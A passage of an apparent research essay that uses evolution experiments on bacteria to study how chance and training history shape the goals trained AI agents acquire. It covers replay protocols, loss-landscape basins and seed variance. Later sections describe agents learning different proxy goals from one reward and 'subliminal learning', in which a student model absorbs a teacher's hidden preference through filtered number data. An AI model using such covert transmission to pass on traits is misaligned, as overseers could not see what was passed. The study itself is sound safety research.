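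In *Adaptation and Divergence in Experimental Populations of the Bacterium Escherichia coli*, Travisano (1993) tested whether this similarity would hold on other sugars. He took one clone from each population and grew it for a day in the same flask as the ancestor. A clone's score was the natural logarithm of the factor by which its numbers grew, minus the same figure for the ancestor. The variances below exclude measurement error.

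| Sugar | Average score | Variance among the 12 clones |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1.32 | 0.005 |
| Maltose | 0.00 | 0.647 |
| Lactose | 1.86 | 4.583 |

On glucose, the differences among clones were too small to distinguish from zero. On maltose, the variance was more than 100 times as large, and scores ranged from −1.64 to 0.94. A clone's score on glucose did not predict its score on maltose. Maltose is two glucose molecules joined together, and the cells break it down in largely the same way, but they import it by a different route. The populations had apparently improved their glucose uptake in different ways, with different side effects.

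These populations started from the same ancestor, underwent the same selection and reached nearly the same final score, yet they responded very differently to conditions they had not evolved in. Their divergence must therefore have been due to chance. Travisano could distinguish more groups of clones by testing more nutrients: at least three with maltose alone, at least four with maltose and lactose together, and at least six with twelve nutrients. A study of trained agents that uses only one or two kinds of probe may likewise underestimate how many different goals they have acquired.

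How much variation selection leaves hidden depends on the environment. Travisano also evolved twelve populations from the same ancestor on maltose, but these responded similarly to glucose.

Side effects in the LTEE left some populations unable to grow on maltose at all, according to the LTEE's *Repeatability of Evolution*. The mutations responsible also made them resistant to phage lambda, a virus they had never encountered. Chihoub and colleagues (2025) introduced mutations into an enzyme at several points along 15,000 generations of adaptation. In fitter bacteria, the mutations had weaker effects on fitness but more severe and widespread side effects. Card and colleagues (2019) exposed LTEE bacteria to antibiotics after decades without any, and found that earlier mutations limited how much resistance some of them could evolve.

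Chance events early in a run can also become part of the history that shapes its later course. Karkare, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, studied 24 populations that had evolved from one ancestor for 8,000 generations with lactose available. In the ancestor, mutations that disabled the gene *lacI* were very beneficial because they shortened the delay before cells began to grow on lactose. These mutations spread in 16 populations but remained undetectable in the other eight.

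Bad luck could not explain the eight populations without the mutation. In the researchers' simulations, it took over in about 92% of populations, even though these were far smaller than the real ones. The researchers then inserted the mutation into bacteria from the eight exceptions, where it was neutral or harmful and reduced fitness on lactose by an average of 7%. These populations had found another way to shorten the delay early on, which made the usual mutation useless. In one of them, the mutation's effect on fitness went from an 8.3% gain to a slight loss within 500 generations. The eight populations were just as fit as the rest, so fitness alone did not reveal the difference.

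### Which traits lose their history

In a second experiment, Travisano founded three new populations from each of the twelve glucose populations and let all 36 evolve on maltose for 1,000 generations. Differences that had arisen by chance in the first experiment now counted as history. By the end, adaptation to maltose was almost five times as important for fitness as history, and history was three times as important as chance. The populations that started out worst on maltose improved the most and largely caught up.

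Travisano and colleagues published this design in 1995 and measured cell size as well as fitness. Cell size is only weakly related to fitness, and history and chance influenced it more than they influenced fitness. This suggests that selection removes differences in the traits it acts on and leaves differences in other traits.

*The roles of history, chance, and natural selection* (Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) found a similar contrast in the antibiotic resistance of *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a major cause of drug-resistant infections. The experiment began with six ancestors that had already evolved resistance to ciprofloxacin over about 80 generations. Three had evolved in biofilms, where cells live attached to a surface, and three as free-floating cells. Each ancestor founded three populations exposed to rising doses of ceftazidime and three exposed to rising doses of imipenem.

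The study measured history and chance as standard deviations and selection as the change in average resistance, then scaled the three to add up to 100%. For ceftazidime resistance, history accounted for 61.7% of the total after three days at a low dose. After 12 days of rising doses, strong selection had weakened the effect of history, whose share fell to 31.4% while selection's share rose from 30.7% to 47.8%.

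History had a much larger effect on resistance to ciprofloxacin, which the bacteria no longer encountered, accounting for 75% of it in the imipenem replay. The average level of ciprofloxacin resistance did not change, but populations from the two groups of ancestors differed. Several biofilm-derived populations lost much of their resistance, often because the original mutation, which had made them more sensitive to the new drugs, reversed exactly. The effects of history tended to disappear where they interfered with the new task and mostly survived elsewhere.

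The researchers set each population's doses according to its ancestor's initial resistance, so populations that started out more resistant faced higher doses. This kept the pressure similar relative to each starting point, but it complicates the comparison because the final conditions differed.

Traits that are not under selection do not always retain the effects of earlier evolution. In *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013) moved 60 lineages of a plant virus that had adapted to different hosts onto tobacco. After 15 rounds of infection, they also tested the lineages on their earlier hosts. Most signs of adaptation to those hosts had gone, although infectivity on one of them still depended weakly on its earlier level. The genomes retained more of their history, with 68 of 94 earlier mutations still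 present.

Historical differences disappeared even faster in fruit flies. For *Laboratory Selection Quickly Erases Historical Differentiation* (2014), Fragata, Simões and colleagues collected flies in Portugal, France and the Netherlands and bred three populations from each place under the same laboratory conditions. Within 22 generations, the groups had converged on every trait measured, including resistance to starvation, which should have mattered little for fitness in the laboratory. Unlike the bacteria, the flies reproduced sexually and began with plenty of genetic variation, so they could adapt without new mutations. With only three populations per group, the experiment could have missed small remaining differences.

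The amount of history in the starting points also matters. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022) used four wild strains of *E. coli*, each either unmodified or carrying one of three added mutations. They evolved three replicates of each version in each of four environments, 192 populations in total. After 2,000 generations, history still affected fitness, while differences among replicates were mostly too small to detect.

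Within a strain, versions that began with higher fitness improved less in 15 of 16 comparisons, much as in Travisano's maltose experiment. This pattern did not appear across strains, and closely related strains did not evolve more similarly than distant ones. Results from checkpoints that share most of their training may therefore generalize poorly to checkpoints that share little.

These experiments suggest that when several goals fit the reward, final training will reduce differences in reward between agents more reliably than differences in their goals. However, the virus and fruit fly results suggest that differences in goals may not always persist.

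### The citrate case

The best-known example of history in the LTEE is the evolution of citrate use in one of its twelve populations. The flasks have contained about twelve times as much citrate as glucose from the beginning, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria in that population evolved a weak ability to do so. By 33,000 generations, descendants that could use all of the citrate had taken over. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after more than 60,000 generations.

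The ability might have required one very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations might have made it easier to evolve. The researchers could test these explanations because they had frozen samples throughout the experiment, much as developers save checkpoints. In *From Here to Eternity* (2015), Lenski calls this "time travel".

Zachary Blount and colleagues revived bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again. If the ability to use citrate depended only on one rare mutation, early and late samples should have been equally likely to evolve it. According to the abstract quoted in Discover's *Historical contingency and evolution in E. coli*, the team found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones were significantly more likely to evolve the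 ability, so some change by about generation 20,000 must have raised their chances.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated what had changed. The first step towards using citrate activates a gene for importing it, and a second mutation is necessary to use it fully. They inserted an active copy of the import gene into the ancestor and into evolved bacteria from many points in the population's history, then measured the effect on fitness:

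- In the ancestor and other early bacteria, the step gave a slight benefit of about 1.7%.
- In the main lineage between about 10,000 and 20,000 generations, it reduced fitness by about 5.4%.
- From 25,000 to 27,000 generations, it had little or no effect.
- From 29,000 generations, it gave a benefit of about 2.4%.

At the start, the step was slightly helpful but would probably have lost out to mutations that improved growth on glucose much more. Later mutations made it harmful, and others then restored its benefit. By that time, adaptation to glucose had slowed enough for a 2.4% advantage to succeed. The outcome depended both on which mutations the bacteria already carried and on what they were competing against.

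Critics argue that none of this history was necessary. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) report that their team obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations by giving *E. coli* only citrate to eat. In another experiment, they kept glucose in the medium but moved the bacteria to fresh flasks weekly instead of daily, and citrate users appeared within one or two weeks. They attribute the long delay in the LTEE to weak, intermittent selection and to its strain of *E. coli*, which has a broken gene that makes the second mutation necessary. The strain in their own experiments doesn't have this defect.

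Leon and colleagues reply that starvation would hide any effect of history. When cells without the first mutation cannot grow at all, that mutation is useful regardless of which others are present, and nothing competes with it. The difference between strains also cannot explain Blount's replays, because the early and late clones all descended from the same ancestor.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) notes that it can mean either an unlikely event or an event that depends on an earlier one. The direct-selection experiments show that evolving the ability to use citrate need not be rare, but not that early and late LTEE bacteria were equally likely to evolve it under the LTEE's own conditions.

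The same trait can therefore depend on history under weak selection but not under strong selection. If the same is true of training, rewarding a goal directly could override an agent's past, while under a reward that two goals satisfy equally well, the agent's past would have more influence on which goal it ends up with. A replay with a stronger or more specific reward than the original would not be a fair test of how much history mattered in the original training.

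### A replay protocol for training runs

Developers can copy a checkpoint exactly and restart it as often as they can afford. A replay experiment on agents could work as follows:

1. **Choose the goals and the probes.** The candidate goals must earn the same reward in the final training but lead to different choices on the probes. In CoinRun, for example, the coin could be on the left, so that an agent has to choose between fetching it and running right.
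2. **Prepare several histories.** Train agents on different earlier tasks, or on the same tasks in a different order, and save a checkpoint from each. Score every checkpoint on the probes, so that it is clear what the final training changed.
3. **Fork each checkpoint.** Start several runs from each one with different seeds. The initial weights come from the checkpoint, so the seed now affects only later random choices, such as the order of the data and which actions the agent tries.
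4. **Apply identical final training.** Use the same levels, rewards, number of steps and learning rates for every run. Any running averages that the training method carries over from earlier steps are part of an agent's history, so either keep them in all runs or reset them in all runs.
5. **Check the reward, then score the probes.** Report separately any agents that did not learn the task. For the others, record the share of probes on which they choose goal A.

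A single checkpoint cannot represent a whole type of earlier training. Travisano's twelve populations evolved on glucose under identical conditions for 2,000 generations, yet they were very different starting points for growth on maltose. To attribute a difference to, say, earlier training on scattered coins, an experimenter would need checkpoints from several separate runs of that training. Otherwise, the difference might come from a quirk of one run.

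### Estimating chance and history

Suppose there are k histories with n runs each. Let y_ij be the score of run j from history i, ȳ_i the average for that history and ȳ the overall average. The calculation uses two mean squares:

MS within = Σ_i Σ_j (y_ij − ȳ_i)² / [k(n − 1)]

MS between = n Σ_i (ȳ_i − ȳ)² / (k − 1)

The estimated variances due to each influence are then

chance = MS within

history = (MS between − MS within) / n.

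The subtraction is necessary because the averages for different histories would vary even if history had no effect. Chance alone gives an average of n runs a variance of chance/n, so the variance of the averages estimates history + chance/n. MS between is n times the variance of the averages. If the estimate for history is negative, researchers usually treat it as zero.

The example below has three histories with four runs each. The scores are the shares of probes on which the agent chooses goal A.

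| History | Scores | Average | Variance among runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.213 |

The squared differences from each history's own average add up to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.66. Dividing by 3 × 3 = 9 gives an MS within of 0.0733. The overall average is 0.533, and the squared differences of the three averages from it add up to 0.1817. Multiplying by 4 and dividing by 2 gives an MS between of 0.3633. So the variance due to chance is 0.0733, and the variance due to history is almost the same, at (0.3633 − 0.0733)/4 = 0.0725.

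Chance and history do not matter equally for any of the three histories. After history 1, agents reliably prefer goal A, and after history 2 they reliably prefer the alternative. After history 3, each agent has a strong preference, but the seed determines which. The average of 0.50 does not show this split, because four agents that each chose at random would have the same average. The estimate for chance does not show it either, because it averages two tiny variances with one 64 times as large.

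The estimates also depend on which checkpoints are in the experiment. Without history 3, the variance due to chance would be 0.003 and the variance due to history 0.179, more than 50 times as large. Xie and colleagues similarly found that history's effect grew with the distance between starting proteins. Any figure for how much history matters in training applies only to a given set of histories, so anyone running the protocol should publish the score of every run as well as the two variances.

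Three histories are also too few for a precise estimate. The standard 95% interval for the ratio of history to chance in this example runs from 0 to about 48. Even this interval assumes that runs vary equally within every history, which is clearly false here. Adding seeds would improve the estimate of chance, but a more precise estimate of history requires more histories.

Scoring each agent on too few probes can inflate the apparent role of chance. If an agent chooses goal A with a probability of 0.85, its score on 20 independent probes has a sampling variance of 0.85 × 0.15/20, or about 0.006, which is larger than the variance among the runs from history 1. With 200 probes, the sampling variance falls to about 0.0006. Travisano dealt with the same problem by measuring each clone several times and subtracting the measurement error. Researchers could do this with trained agents by scoring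 each one on several sets of probes.

### How many seeds are enough?

Four seeds can easily be too few to show that runs from the same checkpoint end up with different goals. If two goals are equally likely, all four runs will end up with the same one 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴). If only one run in ten acquires the less common goal, it will not appear in any of the four runs 66% of the time.

Seeing no cases at all in a larger sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that none of 10 seeds produces a certain goal. If its true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

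(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If a goal is absent from all 10 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 runs without a case, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. For large samples, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Blount found no citrate-using mutants among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, a sample large enough to limit the rate to about one in 2.8 trillion.

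These limits apply to one checkpoint at a time. Ten runs spread evenly over five checkpoints give only two per checkpoint, and finding no cases in two runs is compatible with a rate as high as 78%. With a fixed budget, running more seeds per checkpoint makes rare goals easier to detect but leaves fewer checkpoints for measuring the effect of history.

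## Basins in the loss landscape and when a run settles into one

Replay experiments can show that runs from the same checkpoint end up with different goals, but not what keeps the runs apart afterwards. For neural networks, the counterpart of a fitness landscape is a loss landscape, where each location is one setting of all the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill, so low points take the place of peaks. Researchers can measure the loss anywhere on this landscape, including between two trained networks, so they can test whether and when two runs settled in the same region.

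### What carries over from fitness landscapes

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, show that random mutations and calculated steps sometimes differ only in efficiency. They consider a search that makes random changes to a network's weights, scores each change separately and keeps the best. As the number of tries grows and the changes shrink, the result converges on average to a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. The proof assumes a smooth landscape and a nonzero slope.

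The two methods differ enormously in efficiency, however. In three dimensions, a quarter of random directions lie within 60° of the steepest one. With a million weights, nearly every random direction is within a fraction of a degree of perpendicular to it. But both methods respond only to the nearby landscape, so where either one ends up can depend on where it starts.

A population can also occupy many points in a landscape at once, while a training run occupies only one. *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (Skriloff, 2026) adapted a biological model of alternating environments to small networks trained alternately on two tasks. In the biological model, the outcome depends on how many genotypes produce the same trait. The equivalent quantity for networks explained at most 0.03% of the variation across 9,720 runs. Skriloff suggests this is because a population samples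 many of the equivalent points and a training run does not, but has not tested this. The adaptive walks described earlier also follow a single genotype, so they resemble training more closely than a diverse population does.

The training method affects which parts of the loss landscape a run reaches and how high the barriers are between the resulting networks. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained four kinds of small network on handwritten digits, using either SGD or a method that also takes curvature into account. The curvature-based method found deeper minima that SGD did not reach, with higher barriers between them.

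Loss landscapes also contain many exact duplicates of each solution. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep all their connections, the weights are in a different order but the network computes the same function. A layer of 50 neurons has 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, such arrangements. Two networks can therefore be far apart in weight space and behave identically.

### Why true traps are rare

A true trap is a point from which every small step raises the loss. Suppose that at a flat spot the loss is equally likely to curve up or down in each of n independent directions. The probability that it curves up in all of them is 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for 10 directions and one in 10³⁰ for 100. Nearly all flat spots would then be saddle points, which have at least one way down.

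This calculation overstates the effect, because the directions are not independent and most of them may curve upwards where the loss is already low. But it shows why extra weights tend to add directions in which the loss can still fall. The effect is much weaker on a fully random fitness landscape, where the probability that a genotype is a peak falls only as 1/(N + 1).

Even without true traps, a run may not be able to reach every solution. In 2018, Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that one of Garipov's pairs, trained on the large image collection ImageNet, had started from the same pretrained network. Still, the 2018 results suggested that many solutions belong to one connected valley.

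Finding such a path is very different from training. Draxler's method places a row of points on the straight line between two finished networks and links them with imaginary springs. It then lowers the loss at each point and adds more points wherever the loss between them is still too high. The method needs both networks in advance, whereas a training run has no information about the other end of the path. If the path is level, there is also no slope to move the run along it.

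Noise can even push a network back. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a valley whose loss is

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²,

where y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from its floor and g(y) is how sharply the sides curve. The loss on the floor is zero everywhere. Random batches keep knocking the network off the floor, and each time it slides back, it also moves slightly towards the part of the valley where the sides are gentler. On average, it moves as if it were rolling down a slope proportional to T ln g(y). T is the strength of the noise, which is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

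Di Carlo and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers. Curvature was higher in the middle of the low-loss paths than at the ends, even where the loss was flat. Networks placed partway along a path drifted to the nearest end, sometimes even when this slightly increased the loss. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the theory predicts. The researchers had to keep returning the networks to the path because ordinary SGD moved them off it in other directions. The experiment therefore measured the push along the path but didn't show where unrestricted training would have gone.

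### Barrier height and the convexity gap

Straight lines provide a stricter test than curved paths. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two trained networks and L the loss. Mixing the weights in proportions α and 1 − α gives a network on the line between them. The barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a straight-line average of the losses at its ends:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)],

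where α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier height is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected and count as being in the same basin.

This measure can miss a ridge. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The loss never rises above 0.5, so the barrier height is zero, yet a ridge of height 0.2 separates two low regions. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, therefore use the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height between any two points on the line:

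CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over β and γ of BH(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂),

where β and γ also run from 0 to 1. In the example, the convexity gap is 0.2.

### Barriers between identical functions

Two networks can behave identically despite a barrier between them. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, each of which outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. One neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and the other's are both −1, so the network outputs x. Swapping the neurons leaves the output unchanged, but halfway between the two versions every weight is zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

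In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most barriers between separately trained networks are of this kind and would disappear if the neurons were put in matching order. According to *BUMP* (2026), experiments with the Git Re-Basin method later confirmed this only for networks with a particular type of normalization and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Other researchers extended the result to more designs, and in 2025 to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

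Transformers have further symmetries. For example, multiplying one set of weights by a matrix and another set by the matrix's inverse can leave the network's output exactly the same. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) adjusted both networks with transformations of this kind, chosen to minimize the loss along the line between them. This almost eliminated the barrier between language models with 160 million weights and left only small barriers between models with billions.

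*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that fully re-initialized transformers were linearly connected only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or large text collections. The paper searched for connections by reordering the attention heads (the transformer's parallel units for relating words or image patches to each other), while Li and Shen used a broader family of transformations. The narrower search may therefore have missed transformations that would connect the networks trained on larger datasets.

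A loss barrier between networks with different initial weights is weak evidence that they learned different things, because they may have similar neurons in a different order. Copies of a single checkpoint start with their neurons in the same order, so they are easier to compare.

### When two copies commit to the same basin

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used such copies to find out when a run settles into a basin:

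1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and finish training each one with a different data order and different random alterations to the images.
3. Measure the error of networks along the straight line between the finished copies.
4. Repeat for different values of k.

They called a network stable if the error along the line rose less than 2 percentage points above the average error at its two ends. The table shows when each of five image classifiers became stable.

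| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photos) | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

For all but LeNet, copies made at the start were so far apart that networks between them did no better than random guessing. Frankle and colleagues got the same results when they gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run regardless of k, which suggests that the shorter time later copies had to diverge doesn't explain the pattern.

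Chance determines which basin a network settles into. Once the network has settled, using a new seed for the rest of training no longer changes the basin. Replaying training only from late checkpoints could therefore make chance seem unimportant, because the chance events that determined the basin would already have happened.

When a run becomes stable depends on the measure. ResNet-50 became stable later by training error than by test error, and Inception-v3 was not stable by training error at any point tested. Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the forking test and found that a bump in curvature between the copies remained after the loss barrier had gone. The two copies may therefore stay in separate parts of a basin even when the loss is flat along the line between them.

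The test also can't show how small a disturbance can change the basin, because the copies receive different data throughout. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, gave both copies the same data in the same order and altered one copy once. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier at the end. The same disturbances had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large ones, around 10% of the scale of the initial weights, left a barrier.

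Reordering the neurons did not lower these barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions, although a better method of matching them might still find a connection. Using wider, shallower networks and raising the learning rate more gradually at the start made training less sensitive, but no combination the researchers tried removed the initial instability.

Small random differences in training thus seem to matter for image classifiers only during a short period at the start. An agent's goals need not follow the same schedule. These experiments measured loss on familiar kinds of images, and two goals that earn the same reward might diverge later or without a loss barrier between them.

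### Basins that matched different rules

Juneja and colleagues provide the most direct evidence linking basins to off-distribution behavior. They studied copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, each fine-tuned on one of three tasks. All copies started from the same pretrained weights. For two tasks, the random seed determined the data order and the initial weights of a small output layer. For the third, only the data order varied.

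The main task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well by answering yes whenever the two sentences share the same words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The nurse called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the nurse". A separate test, HANS, consists of pairs on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer.

Juneja and colleagues took the five models that did best on the shared-words part of HANS and the five that did worst. Lines between models in the same group were mostly free of barriers, while lines between the groups crossed a region of high loss. They measured this loss on ordinary MNLI examples, so the loss landscape of the familiar task separated models that differed on HANS, which was unfamiliar. They then calculated the convexity gap for every pair among 100 models and used it, without the HANS scores, to sort the models into two clusters,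 the smaller of which contained 12 models.

The table gives average scores for all three tasks, where higher is better. QQP is the task of recognizing questions with the same meaning, and its off-distribution test contains questions with rearranged words. CoLA is the task of recognizing grammatical sentences, and its off-distribution test uses sentences from different linguistics papers.

| Task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
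|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar examples (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, shared-words part of HANS (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, familiar examples (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, rearranged questions (F1 score) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, familiar examples (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, different sources (correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On HANS, models in the larger cluster were about three times as accurate as those in the smaller one, but they still got 70% of the pairs wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also did worse than the smaller cluster on pairs that test for a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any complete phrase within it. The two clusters therefore seem to follow different rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on unordered words. This resembles agents that learn different proxy goals from the same reward.

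Juneja and colleagues found that a model's position relative to the two clusters predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of its minimum, meaning how much small changes to the weights raise the loss. Sharpness was a poor predictor, although some researchers believe that sharp minima generalize worse than flat ones. Plain distance between weights also produced clear clusters that predicted behavior, so the barrier may not be the most important factor.

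To see whether models could leave a cluster, the researchers followed the QQP models during fine-tuning. Models near the boundary of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one. Those near the center of either cluster moved even closer to it, so more training made them less likely to switch. An early measurement might therefore predict which rule a model will end up using.

The clusters also differed on familiar examples, which is a major caveat. All 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster scored at least one standard deviation below the larger cluster's average on MNLI and at least 1.3 standard deviations below it on HANS. In QQP, the familiar examples separated the clusters more clearly than the rearranged questions did. The researchers also used the same examples to form the clusters and to measure ordinary performance, which could inflate the relationship between cluster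 and ordinary performance.

General quality does not explain everything, however, because models that avoided the phrase shortcut tended to do worse on MNLI. In CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single model out of 48. One model is little evidence, but it matched the others on familiar sentences and outperformed them on new ones, so ordinary performance did not reveal the difference.

Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between models in different MNLI clusters. Loss on familiar examples stayed nearly constant along these paths, but performance on HANS became much worse partway through. A connected region of low loss can therefore contain models that follow very different rules, so a flat path is weak evidence that the models on it share a goal.

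### Do larger models also split into basins?

The pattern did not hold for every model. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but received more pretraining. Its fine-tuned copies did better on HANS and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large as among the BERT models. For BERT itself, the clusters mostly disappeared after a modest change in procedure. The researchers trained the output layer before fine-tuning the rest, which gave all runs nearly the same starting point.

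Later work mostly finds low loss barriers between fine-tuned copies of one model. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such copies typically stay in the pretrained model's basin. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) examines language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Barriers grew with longer training but remained moderate even in heavily overfitted models.

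One possible reason is that fine-tuning often changes little. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) replaced fine-tuning with a single learned vector per layer, which they added to the activations regardless of the input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, this method averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. If fine-tuning mainly activates abilities the model already has, the result may depend heavily on pretraining and only slightly on the fine-tuning seed.

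More pretraining does not always make fine-tuning more predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, disturbing copies of the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a larger language model, less stable when fine-tuned on math problems. The researchers suspect that excessive pretraining can make a model brittle.

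Sharing a basin also does not guarantee the same behavior. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares two copies of a text model fine-tuned with different seeds. Accuracy dropped by only 0.7 percentage points along the line between their weights, yet the copies disagreed on 8.3% of decisions. The model halfway between them disagreed with each copy on less than 5% of decisions, so behavior changed gradually along the line. Checking whether two runs share a basin can therefore reveal large differences between them but miss smaller ones.

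### Subliminal learning and shared starting points

If a shared starting point leads models to similar regions, it may also lead them to respond similarly to the same data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an example they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love, say, cats. The teacher then writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard any output containing anything else. A "student" fine-tuned on these numbers then names cats as its favorite animal more often.

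Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student came from the same model, but not when the two had different initializations. They proposed an explanation that relies on the shared start, which can be simplified as follows. Suppose both models begin with weights θ₀ and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. A small gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is the same multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative.

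The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Learning to imitate the teacher on numbers can shift the same weights that made the teacher prefer cats. If the two models start from different weights, they don't share θ₀ or J, and the argument does not apply.

However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared initialization is not strictly necessary. Using small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families, they counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every student in a control group. The table gives the share of runs in which this happened and, for those runs, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal. The third row refers to the order of the pretraining data for Pythia and to the collection of texts for OLMo.

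| What teacher and student share | Pythia runs | Pythia median gain | OLMo runs | OLMo median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data order or texts only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

Sharing the whole pretrained model made by far the largest difference. Sharing initial weights helped in Pythia, but in OLMo it was no better than sharing neither weights nor texts. The model's whole history up to fine-tuning therefore seems to matter most, not just its initial random weights. The effect also depends on the training method, since pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full set of word probabilities instead of its numbers.

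Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, and that it depended heavily on context. In one case, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when its instructions matched those in training, but only 12.9% when they were blank, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues observed the effect with full fine-tuning, but in a much smaller model. Both studies mainly tested simple preferences, such as a favorite animal, so it is unclear whether a goal that guides long sequences of actions would pass between models as easily.

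## How much runs differ when only the random seed changes

Whether two models share a basin doesn't determine whether they behave alike, so a more direct way to measure the role of chance is to train the same model several times with different seeds and compare how the copies behave. In pretraining, the seed usually sets all the initial weights, but fine-tuned copies start from the same weights, except for any small part added for the new task.

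How much runs differ depends heavily on what one compares. Two models that each answer 60% of questions correctly may give the same answer to every question, or to as few as 20% of them.

### Pretraining: stable accuracy, different answers

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size had ten runs with different seeds, nine new and one existing, for 50 runs in total. Every run used the same collection of English documents, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The seed changed the initial weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into training batches.

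Models of the same size trained with different seeds reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On the four tasks where all sizes did better than guessing, only two of the 50 runs fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were models with 410 million weights whose loss had spiked during training.

The copies agreed much less on individual answers. The researchers measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects for the matches one would expect by luck:

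κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

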